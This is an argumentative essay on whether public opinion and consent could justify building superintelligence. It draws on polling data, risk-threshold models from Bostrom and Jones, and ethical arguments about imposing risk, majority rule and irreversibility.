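Two days after the Future of Life Institute's poll closed, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison began a survey of 2,519 American adults that gives a very different impression. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether they agreed that "regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence", and 49.5 percent disagreed while 26.5 percent agreed. When asked whether it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given the potential benefits, 35.6 percent agreed, 33.8 percent disagreed and the rest took neither side.

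The results differed because the two surveys described different kinds of AI, not because Americans had changed their minds in two days. The Wisconsin respondents had read about self-driving cars and apps that recommend music, while the institute's respondents had read about machines that can outmanoeuvre human organisations and design their own successors. A person can consistently welcome the first and fear the second, so a company would be wrong to cite the Wisconsin survey as support for superintelligence.

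Adding detail to a question can also change the answers, even when the subject stays the same. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites two versions of a question that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute put to Americans in 2023. In both, 72 percent preferred to slow AI down, but the share who preferred to speed it up was 8 percent in the shorter version and 15 percent in the more detailed one.

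The answers a survey offers can also affect its results. The AIMS survey let people say they were uncertain about the pace of AI, and 19 percent did. About half thought it was too fast, 30 percent thought it was fine, and 2.5 percent thought it was too slow. In the 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, almost everyone gave a definite opinion. Part of the apparent rise to 64 percent could therefore come from people who would have said they weren't sure in the AIMS survey.

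Pollsters can reduce these effects. YouGov rewrote a question about AI and extinction because the earlier version assumed that AI could end humanity. In the new version, YouGov listed AI alongside eight other possible causes and asked how likely it was. It then asked people how concerned they were, unless they had called it impossible. YouGov also stopped asking about a pause in AI development beforehand, in case the idea made people think worse of AI.

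Careful wording cannot correct for an unrepresentative sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a discussion of the subject at Harvard University, and compares them with AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was 50.5 percent. The researchers' average was 16.2 percent, and their median was only 5 percent, because a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up. People who choose to attend such a discussion are not typical of the public, and neither are people who volunteer for a consultation on AI.

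### How much risk would people accept?

Most polls ask whether people are worried, not how much risk they would accept in return for something they want. A person's acceptable-risk threshold is the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still let development go ahead. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians that comes close to measuring this threshold. Half would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and twenty more years of life.

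Noetel rightly presents this as a sign of caution, but up to half of Australians might still accept a 1 percent risk. Austin claims that the vast majority would refuse the trade Sam Altman wants the world to accept, yet at 1 percent, on these terms, the public looks evenly split. More people would presumably refuse at the risk of 10 percent or higher that Hubinger has mentioned.

Averaging the levels of risk that people would accept would be misleading. Suppose five of ten friends would accept no risk and the other five would accept 20 percent. Their average threshold is 10 percent, which is unacceptable to half of them. Thresholds probably vary a great deal, because people differ in how they feel about risk in general. *Support for AI Development* (2024) uses a daily survey in which Americans rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Each extra point is associated with about 0.2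 points more support for further development of AI. A vote would therefore partly decide whether cautious people have to live with risks that bolder people accept, or bolder people have to go without benefits they would have risked a lot to get.

Australians agreed more about waiting. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even a fifty-year delay. But it is easier to be patient when answering a survey. A woman whose daughter has an incurable disease might weigh ten years differently if she believed AI would find a treatment in five.

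The same survey shows how much a threshold for acceptable risk depends on the question. Ninety-four percent of the Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, in which the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. A 1 percent risk is 300,000 times as high. If the half who did not refuse the 1 percent risk would have taken it, at least 44 percent of respondents would have accepted that risk while also expecting AI to be as safe as flying. These answers may be consistent, since only one question offered a longer life as a reward. But a government that used them to set a legal limit on risk would get very different limits depending on which answer it chose.

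### Disliking AI and using it

In the 2025 American poll, 46 percent of adults used AI tools at least weekly and 64 percent wanted superhuman AI delayed or banned, so at least one adult in ten must have been in both groups. AI companies might see hypocrisy in that, or a sign that people don't mean what they tell pollsters.

Using a chatbot to draft emails doesn't show that someone wants superintelligence, or even that they want the chatbot, because people may use what they would rather not have. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* mentions a 20-year-old student at the University of North Carolina who thinks she has to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even where it conflicts with her ethics. Gallup found that only 22 percent of her generation was excited about AI. For people in her position, the poll is better evidence of what they want than sales figures are.

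### What the companies have asked the public

Because poll respondents often know little and answer quickly, some researchers give people time to learn first. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll, in which a random sample answers questions, discusses the subject with experts from different sides, and then answers the same questions again. In a series of such polls for electricity companies in Texas in the 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent. Current opinion on superintelligence might also differ greatly from what people would think after a few days' study, and no one can safely assume in which direction.

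AI companies have run several exercises that involve the public, which can be compared by how much power the participants had. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for this, the Democracy Levels framework, and illustrates it with rules about how far an AI system may try to persuade people. At level 0, the company writes the rules itself. At level 1, it asks a public panel for recommendations and decides what to do with them. At level 2, the panel writes the rules, and they take effect unless the company vetoes them by a procedure it set in advance. At level 3, the company has no veto.

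At level 4, the company also no longer chooses when to ask, because certain events, such as the deployment of a new model, automatically start a binding process. At level 5, democratic institutions decide when and how to hold such processes.

The table's placements of Collective Constitutional AI, Meta's forums on AI and Meta's Oversight Board come from Ovadya and colleagues. The other two placements use the same definitions. Most of the details about participants come from Noema.

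| Exercise | Participants | What they considered | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on cyberbullying, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality | 1 |
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot to follow | 1 |
| Meta's two forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each, from several countries | Chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivities, storage of data | 1 |
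| Anthropic's interviews by AI, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | How they use AI and what they hope to use it for | 1 at most |
| Meta's Oversight Board, rulings on posts | Board members, not a representative sample | Whether Meta handled individual posts correctly | 4 |

Level 1 has some value. Anthropic later used one clause from the public's principles to train a model that it released. But the company chose which clause, and the thousand participants could have done nothing if it had used none. OpenAI's programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, barely reached that level. In 2023 it paid ten teams, out of nearly a thousand applicants, to test ways of asking the public about the use of AI. Hélène Landemore, who advised the programme, complains in Noema that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

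The Oversight Board is the only body in the table with binding power, but it has the least democratic membership and was not designed to represent the public. It can overrule Meta on a single post, while its opinions on Meta's general policies are only advice, which places them at level 1.

All of these exercises took the technology's existence for granted and asked how it should behave, or how people would like to use it. None asked whether companies should build more powerful AI. Opinion polls have asked that question, but their respondents had only a few minutes to think and no power over the decision.

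Landemore's proposed global consultation would come closer. Participants would say what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", what nobody should ever allow it to do, and who should govern it. Someone who objected to superintelligence could say so. But the AI models that summarised millions of answers might report a flat refusal as one concern among many, and AI companies would control those models.

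Ovadya and colleagues leave open which decisions should be democratic, but they think the case is stronger when a decision harms other people, when those people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify consulting them. Their examples include deciding how safe a more capable model must be before its release. Building superintelligence meets all three conditions better than most of the subjects that companies have put to the public. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against giving binding power to a badly run process, since that would bind everyone to a bad decision. An assembly on superintelligence would need representative members and good evidence before its refusal should stop a company.

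### Why a poll cannot authorise anything

If a woman once told a market researcher that she approved of operations, a surgeon could not treat her answer as permission to operate on her. She answered in a few seconds, about surgery in general, and nobody had told her that her answer would decide anything. Poll respondents are in the same position. Even if 64 percent of Americans had said they wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, they would not have consented to the risk for themselves, let alone for everyone else.

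For the same reason, the actual 64 percent did not impose a ban. But polls are more useful to critics of AI companies than to the companies, because showing that consent is missing takes less evidence than showing that it was given. If the woman told the market researcher that she would never have an operation, the surgeon would have a good reason to doubt that she had agreed to one. Likewise, a company that claimed the American public supported its plans for superintelligence would have to explain away the 2025 poll and the 2026 surveys. The company could fairly point out that Americans like many other kinds of AI.

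Americans have had real power over AI mainly where companies need land. Axios reports that a $6 billion data centre in Missouri came to a halt after voters threw out half the city council over it. They were deciding about a building near their homes, not the future of humanity, and people elsewhere who might have benefited from it had no vote. But local voters could remove the officials responsible, which people can't do by answering a poll.

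## Would a reasonable person accept the gamble?

Even if polls show that people oppose superintelligence, its defenders can argue that people would accept it if they understood what it offered. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that everyone now alive will die anyway, and thinks only advanced AI could plausibly prevent this. Decker believes people would take "some risk of death in exchange for immortality" if offered it.

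One argument for accepting the gamble rests on hypothetical consent. AI could end most disease and poverty, and informed people would accept some risk of death in return. So a company that imposes no more risk than they would accept wrongs nobody, just as surgeons do not wrong an unconscious woman by stopping her bleeding.

The argument could fail if reasonable people would turn the gamble down, or if they have a right to decide for themselves even when they would take it.

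### The highest acceptable risk

Call the value of a person's life without advanced AI V0, and its value if AI succeeds V1. Let p be the probability that AI kills her, and count death as zero. Without AI she has V0. With AI she has a chance of 1 − p of getting V1, which is worth (1 − p) × V1 on average. The gamble is worth taking if that is more than V0, so her acceptable-risk threshold is:

1 − V0/V1

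Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years, and successful AI would give her 400. If she values every year equally, she should accept a risk of death from AI of up to 1 − 40/400, or 90 percent. At that threshold, a one-in-ten chance of 400 years is worth as much to her as the 40 years she already expects.

Hardly anyone would accept such a gamble. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a simpler bet, a coin flip in which heads doubles your remaining years and tails kills you at once. Measured by expected years of life, this is an even bet, so any small bonus should make it attractive. Bostrom suspects that few people would take it even if heads also paid $10,000.

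One explanation is that distant years count for less. The woman wants to see her children grow up, but she may have no plans for the year 2390. Bostrom allows for this with a fairly gentle curve from health economics, which would lower her threshold only from 90 to about 82 percent. Steeper curves would lower it much further. If each further 40 years is worth half as much to her as the 40 before, then 400 years are worth just under twice as much as the first 40, and her threshold is 50 percent. If each is worth a tenth as much as the one before, it is 10 percent. AI offers her the same 360 extra years in every case, and learning more about AI would not settle how much she should value them.

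The acceptable level of risk also depends on age. Suppose AI would add twenty years to everyone's life, and all years count equally. An 80-year-old with 8 years left should accept a risk of up to 71 percent, since 1 − 8/28 is about 0.71. A 20-year-old with 60 years left should accept no more than 25 percent. A grandmother and her grandson could therefore disagree about a 50 percent risk, and neither would be mistaken. She might still refuse for his sake. Bostrom thinks such feelings roughly cancel out because the young also love their grandparents, but they may not, since a grandmother willing to risk her own remaining years may be very unwilling to risk her grandson's sixty.

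### Wealth matters less than longer life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones applies the same formula to society as a whole, asking what a planner should do to maximise total wellbeing. This differs slightly from asking what each person would agree to, but the planner's answer depends on the same individual gains and losses.

In Jones's first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year, and every year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to consuming more, so at some point further growth is no longer worth the added risk.

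How long the planner should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With an annual extinction risk of 1 percent, if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the planner should run the AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times as rich, with a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the planner should switch the AI off immediately in both cases. Jones describes the two risk figures as "completely made up", which is a good reason not to base a policy on these results.

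His second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live to 100 on average. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that the planner should accept for each of four possible prizes.

| Wellbeing from each doubling of consumption | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
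|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as from the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half as much as from the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter as much as from the last | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth could justify a risk of only 7 percent because, if each doubling of consumption adds half as much good as the last, there is a limit to how much good consumption can do. By Jones's figures, the average American is already six-sevenths of the way to that limit, so a jump to it would justify a risk of 1 − 6/7, or about 14 percent. Ordinary growth would eventually cover most of the remaining distance without AI, which halves the figure to about 7 percent.

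Longer life has no such ceiling in the model, so it raises the thresholds in the lower rows to between 27 and 30 percent. A company that promises to make everyone rich therefore has a much weaker case for taking risks than one that can credibly promise to cure cancer and slow ageing.

Jones also notes that the poor should be more willing to gamble than the rich, because extra consumption does them more good. A farmer who can't afford a doctor might reasonably accept a risk that a comfortable Californian would refuse. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each person's risk of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse than that, partly because it would prevent future generations from existing, and they would want lower thresholds for acceptable risk.

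### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom, who became well known for warning about superintelligence, now thinks developing it is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI companies often make. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table but will certainly die before long without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

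He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years, so the threshold would be 97 percent. Even twenty extra years would justify a risk of 33 percent. He counts only people alive now and values all their years equally.

Delay is an alternative to launching now or never, because researchers may be able to make AI safer in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates the best delay. In his tables, it is about eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and more than nine years if the risk starts at 50 percent. If safety research makes no progress, it is best to launch at once, even at a risk of 95 percent.

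That last result depends heavily on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year 3 percent less than the year before and safety does not improve, launching is never worth a 50 percent risk, although a 20 percent risk is still acceptable. Bostrom often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it fully, because researchers would learn most from studying the finished system. He does not propose this as a policy, partly because a badly run pause could lead people to continue the work in secret or require very intrusive enforcement.

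The surgery comparison is fair about the odds, but the heart patient chooses the operation for himself. Häggström's main complaint in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom says "not a word about consent". Häggström wants at least "a solid majority of the world's population" to agree, though he does not ask for unanimity.

Häggström also doubts that Bostrom has described what people want. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a thousand years of life. The Australian survey gives him some support, since half the respondents refused a 1 percent risk even though the reward included twenty more years of life. Bostrom's formula would justify a 33 percent risk for those years alone.

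Perhaps those Australians had not thought it through, or did not believe anyone could deliver the twenty years. But people also want things that a count of life-years leaves out. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentioned happy lives for their children, a world that does not end and a world they can understand, and the reply accepted that people have such wishes. If most people would still refuse after careful thought, defenders of the gamble would have to either call most people unreasonable or give up the claim that reasonable people would accept it. Häggström considers it paternalism to override most people's wishes for their own good.

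### The people who would die waiting

Matthew Barnett, who doubts that a society can consent to anything, defends faster AI development because of its benefits to people alive today. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point.

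A rough count of deaths supports him in both cases. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year and 620 million in a decade (Barnett puts the decade's toll at nearly a billion). With eight billion people alive, ten points of extinction risk amount to 800 million expected deaths, and one point to 80 million. So the one-year delay saves far more lives than are lost during it, and the ten-year delay saves far fewer.

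The same calculation conflicts with public opinion in a less extreme case. Most of the Australians surveyed would wait ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. If the catastrophe is extinction, waiting would prevent 360 million expected deaths, but 620 million people would die in the meantime. This comparison assumes that AI would save all 620 million. If it saved only half of them, waiting would lead to slightly fewer expected deaths. The result therefore depends heavily on how soon AI could produce treatments and get them to patients, which nobody knows.

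Barnett thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He expects AI to become safer through use, as aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia did. But this requires people to learn from accidents, as they did from steamboat explosions, and an accident that caused extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

A total also doesn't show who bears the risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. A repairman could stop it, but would have a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, yet Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because it would be unfair to him. The choice about AI also sets some people's lives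 against others', since a delay is worst for people who are old or ill and a disastrous launch would take the most years from the young.

Decker denies that extinction is special, calling it "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". But that is true of every killing. If a man poisons a neighbour who would have lived another thirty years, the neighbour loses those years, even though he would have died eventually.

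### Taking a 2 percent risk again and again

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, gave a much lower threshold than Bostrom's formula would suggest. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), he wrote that he might accept a probability of existential catastrophe as high as 2 percent "in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions". He called this threshold his "Faust parameter", after the scholar of legend who traded his soul for knowledge.

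Some readers took Aaronson's 2 percent threshold for his estimate of the danger. A threshold is the highest risk someone would accept, which can change independently of the risk they expect. Aaronson's estimate of the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction was also around 2 percent. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. He later wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about a book that predicts disaster, that the book's authors had seen further ahead than he had and that "the least I can do is update". Someone whose threshold stays at 2 percent while their estimate rises to 5 percent should change their answer from yes to no.

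Häggström replies that far smaller risks are also serious. If releasing a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. A new aircraft with the same expected death toll would have trouble getting certified. Häggström does not treat this calculation as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether to trust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

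His other reply is that the gamble would be repeated. If a 2 percent risk is acceptable for one new model, it seems equally acceptable for the next, and for every rival company's models. The chance of surviving 35 such releases is 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49 percent. Humanity would by then more likely be extinct than alive, even though no single decision had exceeded the threshold.

The real risk may not build up so steadily. The calculation assumes that each release is equally dangerous and that surviving one is no evidence about the next. After 34 harmless models, people might reasonably worry less about a very similar thirty-fifth, but they should worry more if it was far more capable. Still, a threshold of 2 percent makes sense only as a limit on the total risk. To stay within it over 35 equally risky releases, each could carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700, and competing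 companies would have to share the 2 percent.

Häggström won't name his own threshold, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model.

### The patient nobody asked

Suppose the odds are good enough that a reasonable person would accept them. It still doesn't follow that a company may impose the risk.

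A surgeon is removing a man's gallbladder and notices that he also has a hernia. Repairing it now would spare him a second operation, and he would certainly say yes if he were awake. But the hernia is not urgent and the surgeon can ask him tomorrow, so she has to leave it alone. If she repairs it anyway, he may be delighted with the result and still have a legitimate complaint, because the decision was his even though she correctly guessed what he would decide.

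A surgeon may guess at the wishes of an unconscious, bleeding woman only until she wakes up, whereas AI companies can ask people now. Defenders of hypothetical consent might answer that eight billion people can never all agree, so humanity is always in the unconscious woman's position and a good guess is the best anyone can do.

That would be a strong reply if nobody knew anything about humanity's wishes. But if the woman carried a signed card refusing blood transfusions, the surgeons could not ignore it just because a reasonable person would want blood. The American polls are less definite than a signed card, but they are better evidence of what people want than a formula is.

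The guess about the woman is also safe because almost everyone wants surgeons to stop their bleeding. People agree much less about AI, where the thresholds range from under 1 percent to 97 percent. Hansson makes this point more generally. Some reasonable people choose whatever has the best average result, while others guard against the worst, and he knows of no argument that they would all settle on one rule. Without such an argument, a developer who appeals to what "we" would accept is choosing whose views to follow.

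Developers may also be poor judges of the right risk threshold. An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks. An ageing billionaire who hopes to live for centuries may sincerely believe that everyone would make the same choice.

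### Risks people may impose without asking

Opponents of AI companies cannot simply say that it is wrong to endanger people without their consent. Decker points out that people do this to each other every day. A commuter might run someone over, and a friend who comes to dinner might pass on the flu. The philosopher Robert Nozick recognised in the 1970s that ordinary life would stop if people had to avoid every risk that others had not agreed to.

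Nozick thought the obvious solution, that only risks above a certain size violate anyone's rights, fitted badly with the usual idea of rights. Stealing a pin from someone violates their rights, however little the pin is worth, so it is hard to see why exposing them to a small risk of death would not.

Decker concludes that critics who argue about the size of a risk have accepted that only consequences matter. But the size of a risk can be one of several things that matter. For example, people judge a driver who speeds to get a dying child to hospital differently from one who speeds for fun, even if both are equally likely to hit someone.

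Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what could override it. A greater benefit to society is not enough, because a factory could then poison its neighbours for the profit of people who live far away. Requiring every risky act to benefit each person it endangers would be too strict, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive to work. But she does gain from living in a society where everyone may drive, including her and the people who bring her food. People can also exchange risks and benefits less directly. She may live near a factory whose products she never uses, while its customers live near one that makes her medicine.

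Even a system that benefits everyone can be unjust. Hansson imagines a society whose upper class leads a protected life while the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. So he proposes that nobody should face a risk unless it belongs to "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, reaches a similar compromise. People have a right not to face a risk of serious harm without sufficient reason, but they also have a right to do some things that endanger others, because forbidding all such things would leave nobody free to act. This second right protects driving and having friends to dinner. Building superintelligence is harder to defend as an ordinary freedom, since a ban would leave nearly everyone's daily life unchanged. Its developers would have to argue that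 the benefits are sufficient reason to impose the risk.

Neither philosopher's test requires developers to get everyone's agreement. This makes Hansson's proposal more promising for AI companies than hypothetical consent, because they could try to meet it by making the gamble good for each person and sharing the gains fairly. It would also be far more demanding than a calculation of average benefits. The thresholds of 90 and 97 percent assume that everyone who survives gets the extra years. If a nurse in Lagos will never be able to afford the treatments, and gains nothing else, V1 is no higher than V0 for her and her threshold is zero. She currently has no enforceable claim to a share of anything AI companies earn or discover, but she would face the same risk of extinction as their shareholders.

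## Would public approval make a risk of human extinction acceptable?

Hansson and Steigleder would let people impose some risks that nobody has agreed to, if the reasons are good enough. Defenders of the sufficiency claim start from agreement instead. People may take risks with their own lives. If ten climbers agree to climb together, knowing there is a 10 percent chance that an avalanche will kill them all, none of them wrongs the others. An onlooker might think them foolish but could not complain on their behalf. If agreement can make such a risk acceptable for ten people, perhaps it could do the same for eight billion.

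Ryan Greenblatt came close to this view when he told Barnett that broad consent could make a substantial risk of violent disempowerment acceptable. Extinction is a harder case for the view, because people might survive disempowerment. Greenblatt also asked what a hundred randomly chosen English speakers would decide about the trade-off between risk and speed after spending several months with experts. Barnett guessed that they would keep development at roughly its current pace, with somewhat more regulation. He added that he probably wouldn't change his mind even if the group called for a pause.

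The sufficiency claim is attractive partly because the alternative is to overrule people. Almost everyone might study the risk and still want to take it in the hope of a cure for cancer. A regulator who forbade it would then be making the choice for them, and some of them would die of cancer as a result. Häggström complains of paternalism when companies gamble against people's wishes, and officials who refuse to let willing people gamble seem open to the same complaint.

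### A referendum with 70 percent in favour

Suppose a worldwide referendum is held on building superintelligence, which would carry a 10 percent chance of human extinction, and 70 percent vote yes. To make the case that public approval is sufficient as strong as possible, assume also that all adults vote and understand the risk, and that the companies have guaranteed everyone a fair share of the benefits.

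Approval by 70 percent of adults would be a landslide in most elections, but the yes voters would still be a minority of the people at risk, because about 30 percent of the world's population is under 18. Of eight billion people, about 3.9 billion (49 percent) would have agreed, 1.7 billion would have refused, and 2.4 billion would have been too young to vote. A 10 percent chance of killing everyone means about 410 million expected deaths among people who had not agreed.

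The climbers gave permission only for themselves. If seven of them wanted to cross the slope and three wanted to turn back, the seven would have no right to drag the others along on the rope. Each person has her own right to life, so only she can waive it. A majority may vote to raise her taxes but not to take her kidney, even if the kidney would save someone else.

Defenders of the referendum can answer that a 10 percent risk of death is not the same as death, and that nobody has a right to be free of all risk. That is true, but they still have to justify imposing this risk, and the result of the vote cannot do that. Suppose 70 percent of a town wanted to test a promising but dangerous drug on everyone by putting it in the water supply. The other 30 percent could fairly ask what entitled their neighbours to include them, and it would not be enough to reply that most of the town wanted the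 test.

Children are a separate problem, because parents can accept risks for them only within limits that don't apply to decisions about themselves. An adult Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion and die, but courts in Britain and the United States will usually order one for that person's child. Parents have to act in the child's interests, so a mother whose daughter has a fatal heart defect may agree to an operation that kills one patient in ten, but she may not take a healthy daughter across a slope prone to avalanches.

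On Bostrom's figures, superintelligence would be more like the operation. If every year of life counts equally, a ten-year-old who has 70 years left without superintelligence, and could expect 1,400 if it went well, should accept a risk of up to 95 percent. A mother who found that convincing could perhaps vote yes for her daughter's sake. But the referendum would also expose children to the risk when both their parents had voted no, and no court would let strangers enrol a healthy child in a dangerous trial over her parents' objections.

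### Losing for good

People who lose an election usually accept the result, partly because they expect another election. A party that opposes a tax can campaign to abolish it. The winners also have a reason to treat the losers decently, because the winners may lose next time. *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (Andrae 2017) quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski's remark that in a democracy "nothing is decided definitively".

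Andrae points out that repealing a decision does not always undo its effects. A parliament can vote to close its nuclear power stations, but the waste will still need careful storage for ten thousand years. After a vote to allow superintelligence, a later parliament could withdraw permission, but this would not help if the systems had already escaped human control. After human extinction, there would be no parliament left to reverse the decision.

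In 1983, the West German social scientists Bernd Guggenberger and Claus Offe argued that majority rule has limits, and irreversible decisions were central to their argument. Their essay *Politik aus der Basis* appeared in the week that the West German parliament approved the stationing of new American nuclear missiles. Protesters had also been fighting a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, where local people feared that the upper Rhine would become as industrial as the Ruhr. Supporters of such projects could point to clear majorities, but Guggenberger and Offe replied that nobody may "change the world" with 51 percent of the vote.

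Guggenberger and Offe were defending majority rule, which they thought politicians were weakening by using it for decisions it could not legitimise. They followed John Locke in arguing that a majority can bind a minority only within a community that everyone has agreed to form. A person who loses a vote on taxes still gains from living in a country that settles disputes by voting instead of fighting. But if the state itself endangers people's survival, they are in effect back in the lawless condition that they formed a state to escape. Guggenberger and Offe concluded that an outvoted minority must never have more at stake than the peace that majority rule brings, and wrote that people do not let themselves be outvoted on existential questions.

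Guggenberger and Offe's argument is partly a prediction that frightened minorities will resist, and that could happen even if they are wrong. They also give great weight to how a minority sees its own situation, so a group that wrongly believed vaccines to be lethal could use their argument to reject a vaccination law. In the imaginary referendum, however, both sides accept that the risk is 10 percent, so the people who voted no are not mistaken about what they stand to lose.

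A no vote can also be irreversible for some of the people who voted yes, because they would die before a second referendum. They would include patients whom superintelligence might have saved. But the surviving yes voters could campaign for another vote, and might win more easily once researchers had reduced the risk. Opponents would not have that chance if a yes vote led to extinction.

Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, draws on Offe's work to ask when countries that lose a vote in the European Union are likely to accept the result. They are more likely to accept it if a later vote could reverse the decision, if they do not care much more about the issue than the winners do, and if they are not all in the same region. A later vote plainly could not reverse a decision to build superintelligence. The losing voters might also be concentrated in one region, because if attitudes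 to AI products are any guide, a global majority could include most Chinese and Indonesian voters and leave most Americans on the losing side.

An outvoted country can also leave the European Union, as Britain later did. Following the sociologist Georg Simmel, Vobruba distinguishes people who recognise a decision as their own community's from people who give in because resistance is hopeless. When the losers cannot leave, Vobruba calls their compliance subjugation rather than recognition. People who voted against superintelligence could not escape its risks by moving elsewhere.

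### Speed limits and wars

Yet majorities do impose deadly risks on people who object. Politicians who raise a speed limit know that more people will probably die, including some who opposed the change. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.2 million people die on the road each year. That is roughly one death in fifty, so the average person has around a 2 percent lifetime risk of dying this way. The risk in the referendum is five times as high, but hardly anyone thinks governments need unanimous consent before they let people drive.

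The size of the risk therefore explains only part of the difference, because people's control over the risk also matters. A nervous person can drive slowly, take the train or live on a quiet street, and a council that sees too many crashes can lower the speed limit the following year.

Extinction also differs from an individual death because it leaves no survivors. A father who might die next year still has a good reason to plant an orchard for his children, but he has less reason if they might die with him. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model of this difference. In the model, the risk of dying early makes people less willing to put off consumption, but the effect is weaker if they care about their children, who would still benefit from the savings. The risk of human extinction always reduces people's willingness to wait, because nobody would be left to benefit.

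Conscription is a much harder case than speed limits. About one in eight of the British men who served in the First World War died, a higher risk than in the referendum. From 1916, Parliament forced men to serve whether or not they supported the war. If a democracy may force people to take that risk, it is hard to insist that a majority may never expose a minority to a 10 percent risk of death.

Some people conclude that conscription is always wrong. Those who accept it usually have in mind a country facing invasion, where refusing to fight would endanger everyone, including the objectors. The 1916 law still let conscientious objectors apply for exemption. The referendum offers no exemptions, and the majority mainly wants to gain something rather than fend off an attack. Bostrom could reply that the majority also faces a deadly threat, because old age will kill everyone now alive. But a country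 that refuses to fight may lose its freedom for good, whereas people who reject superintelligence this year can still build it later. The comparison with war would be closer if a rival were certain to build it first.

Nuclear deterrence may be the closest real case. For decades, elected governments have kept weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people, many of them in countries that had no vote on the matter. The West German protesters did not think their government's majority settled whether this was permissible. Guggenberger and Offe mention that warning times for an attack were about to fall from fifteen minutes to six, and suggest it was easy to see why a growing minority found this unbearable. Deterrence is a useful precedent only if it was permissible, and its defenders justify it, like war, as protection against something worse.

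These cases show that a majority may sometimes endanger people who object, but not that the referendum would make the gamble permissible. Drivers can point out that driving benefits nearly everyone, and wartime governments can appeal to self-defence. A vote may determine who has the right to decide whether to take such risks, but those people still need a good reason to endanger others' lives.

### If everyone alive agreed

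Now suppose that all eight billion people in the world vote yes. Each of them understands the 10 percent risk, will share fairly in the benefits and is free to refuse. The example assumes an unrealistic world without children, because babies cannot consent.

If the vote were unanimous, much of the case against the referendum would disappear, because nobody would be exposing others to a danger they had rejected. The voters would be in the same position as the ten climbers. But they would all have to keep agreeing until the launch, because a single change of mind would end the unanimity.

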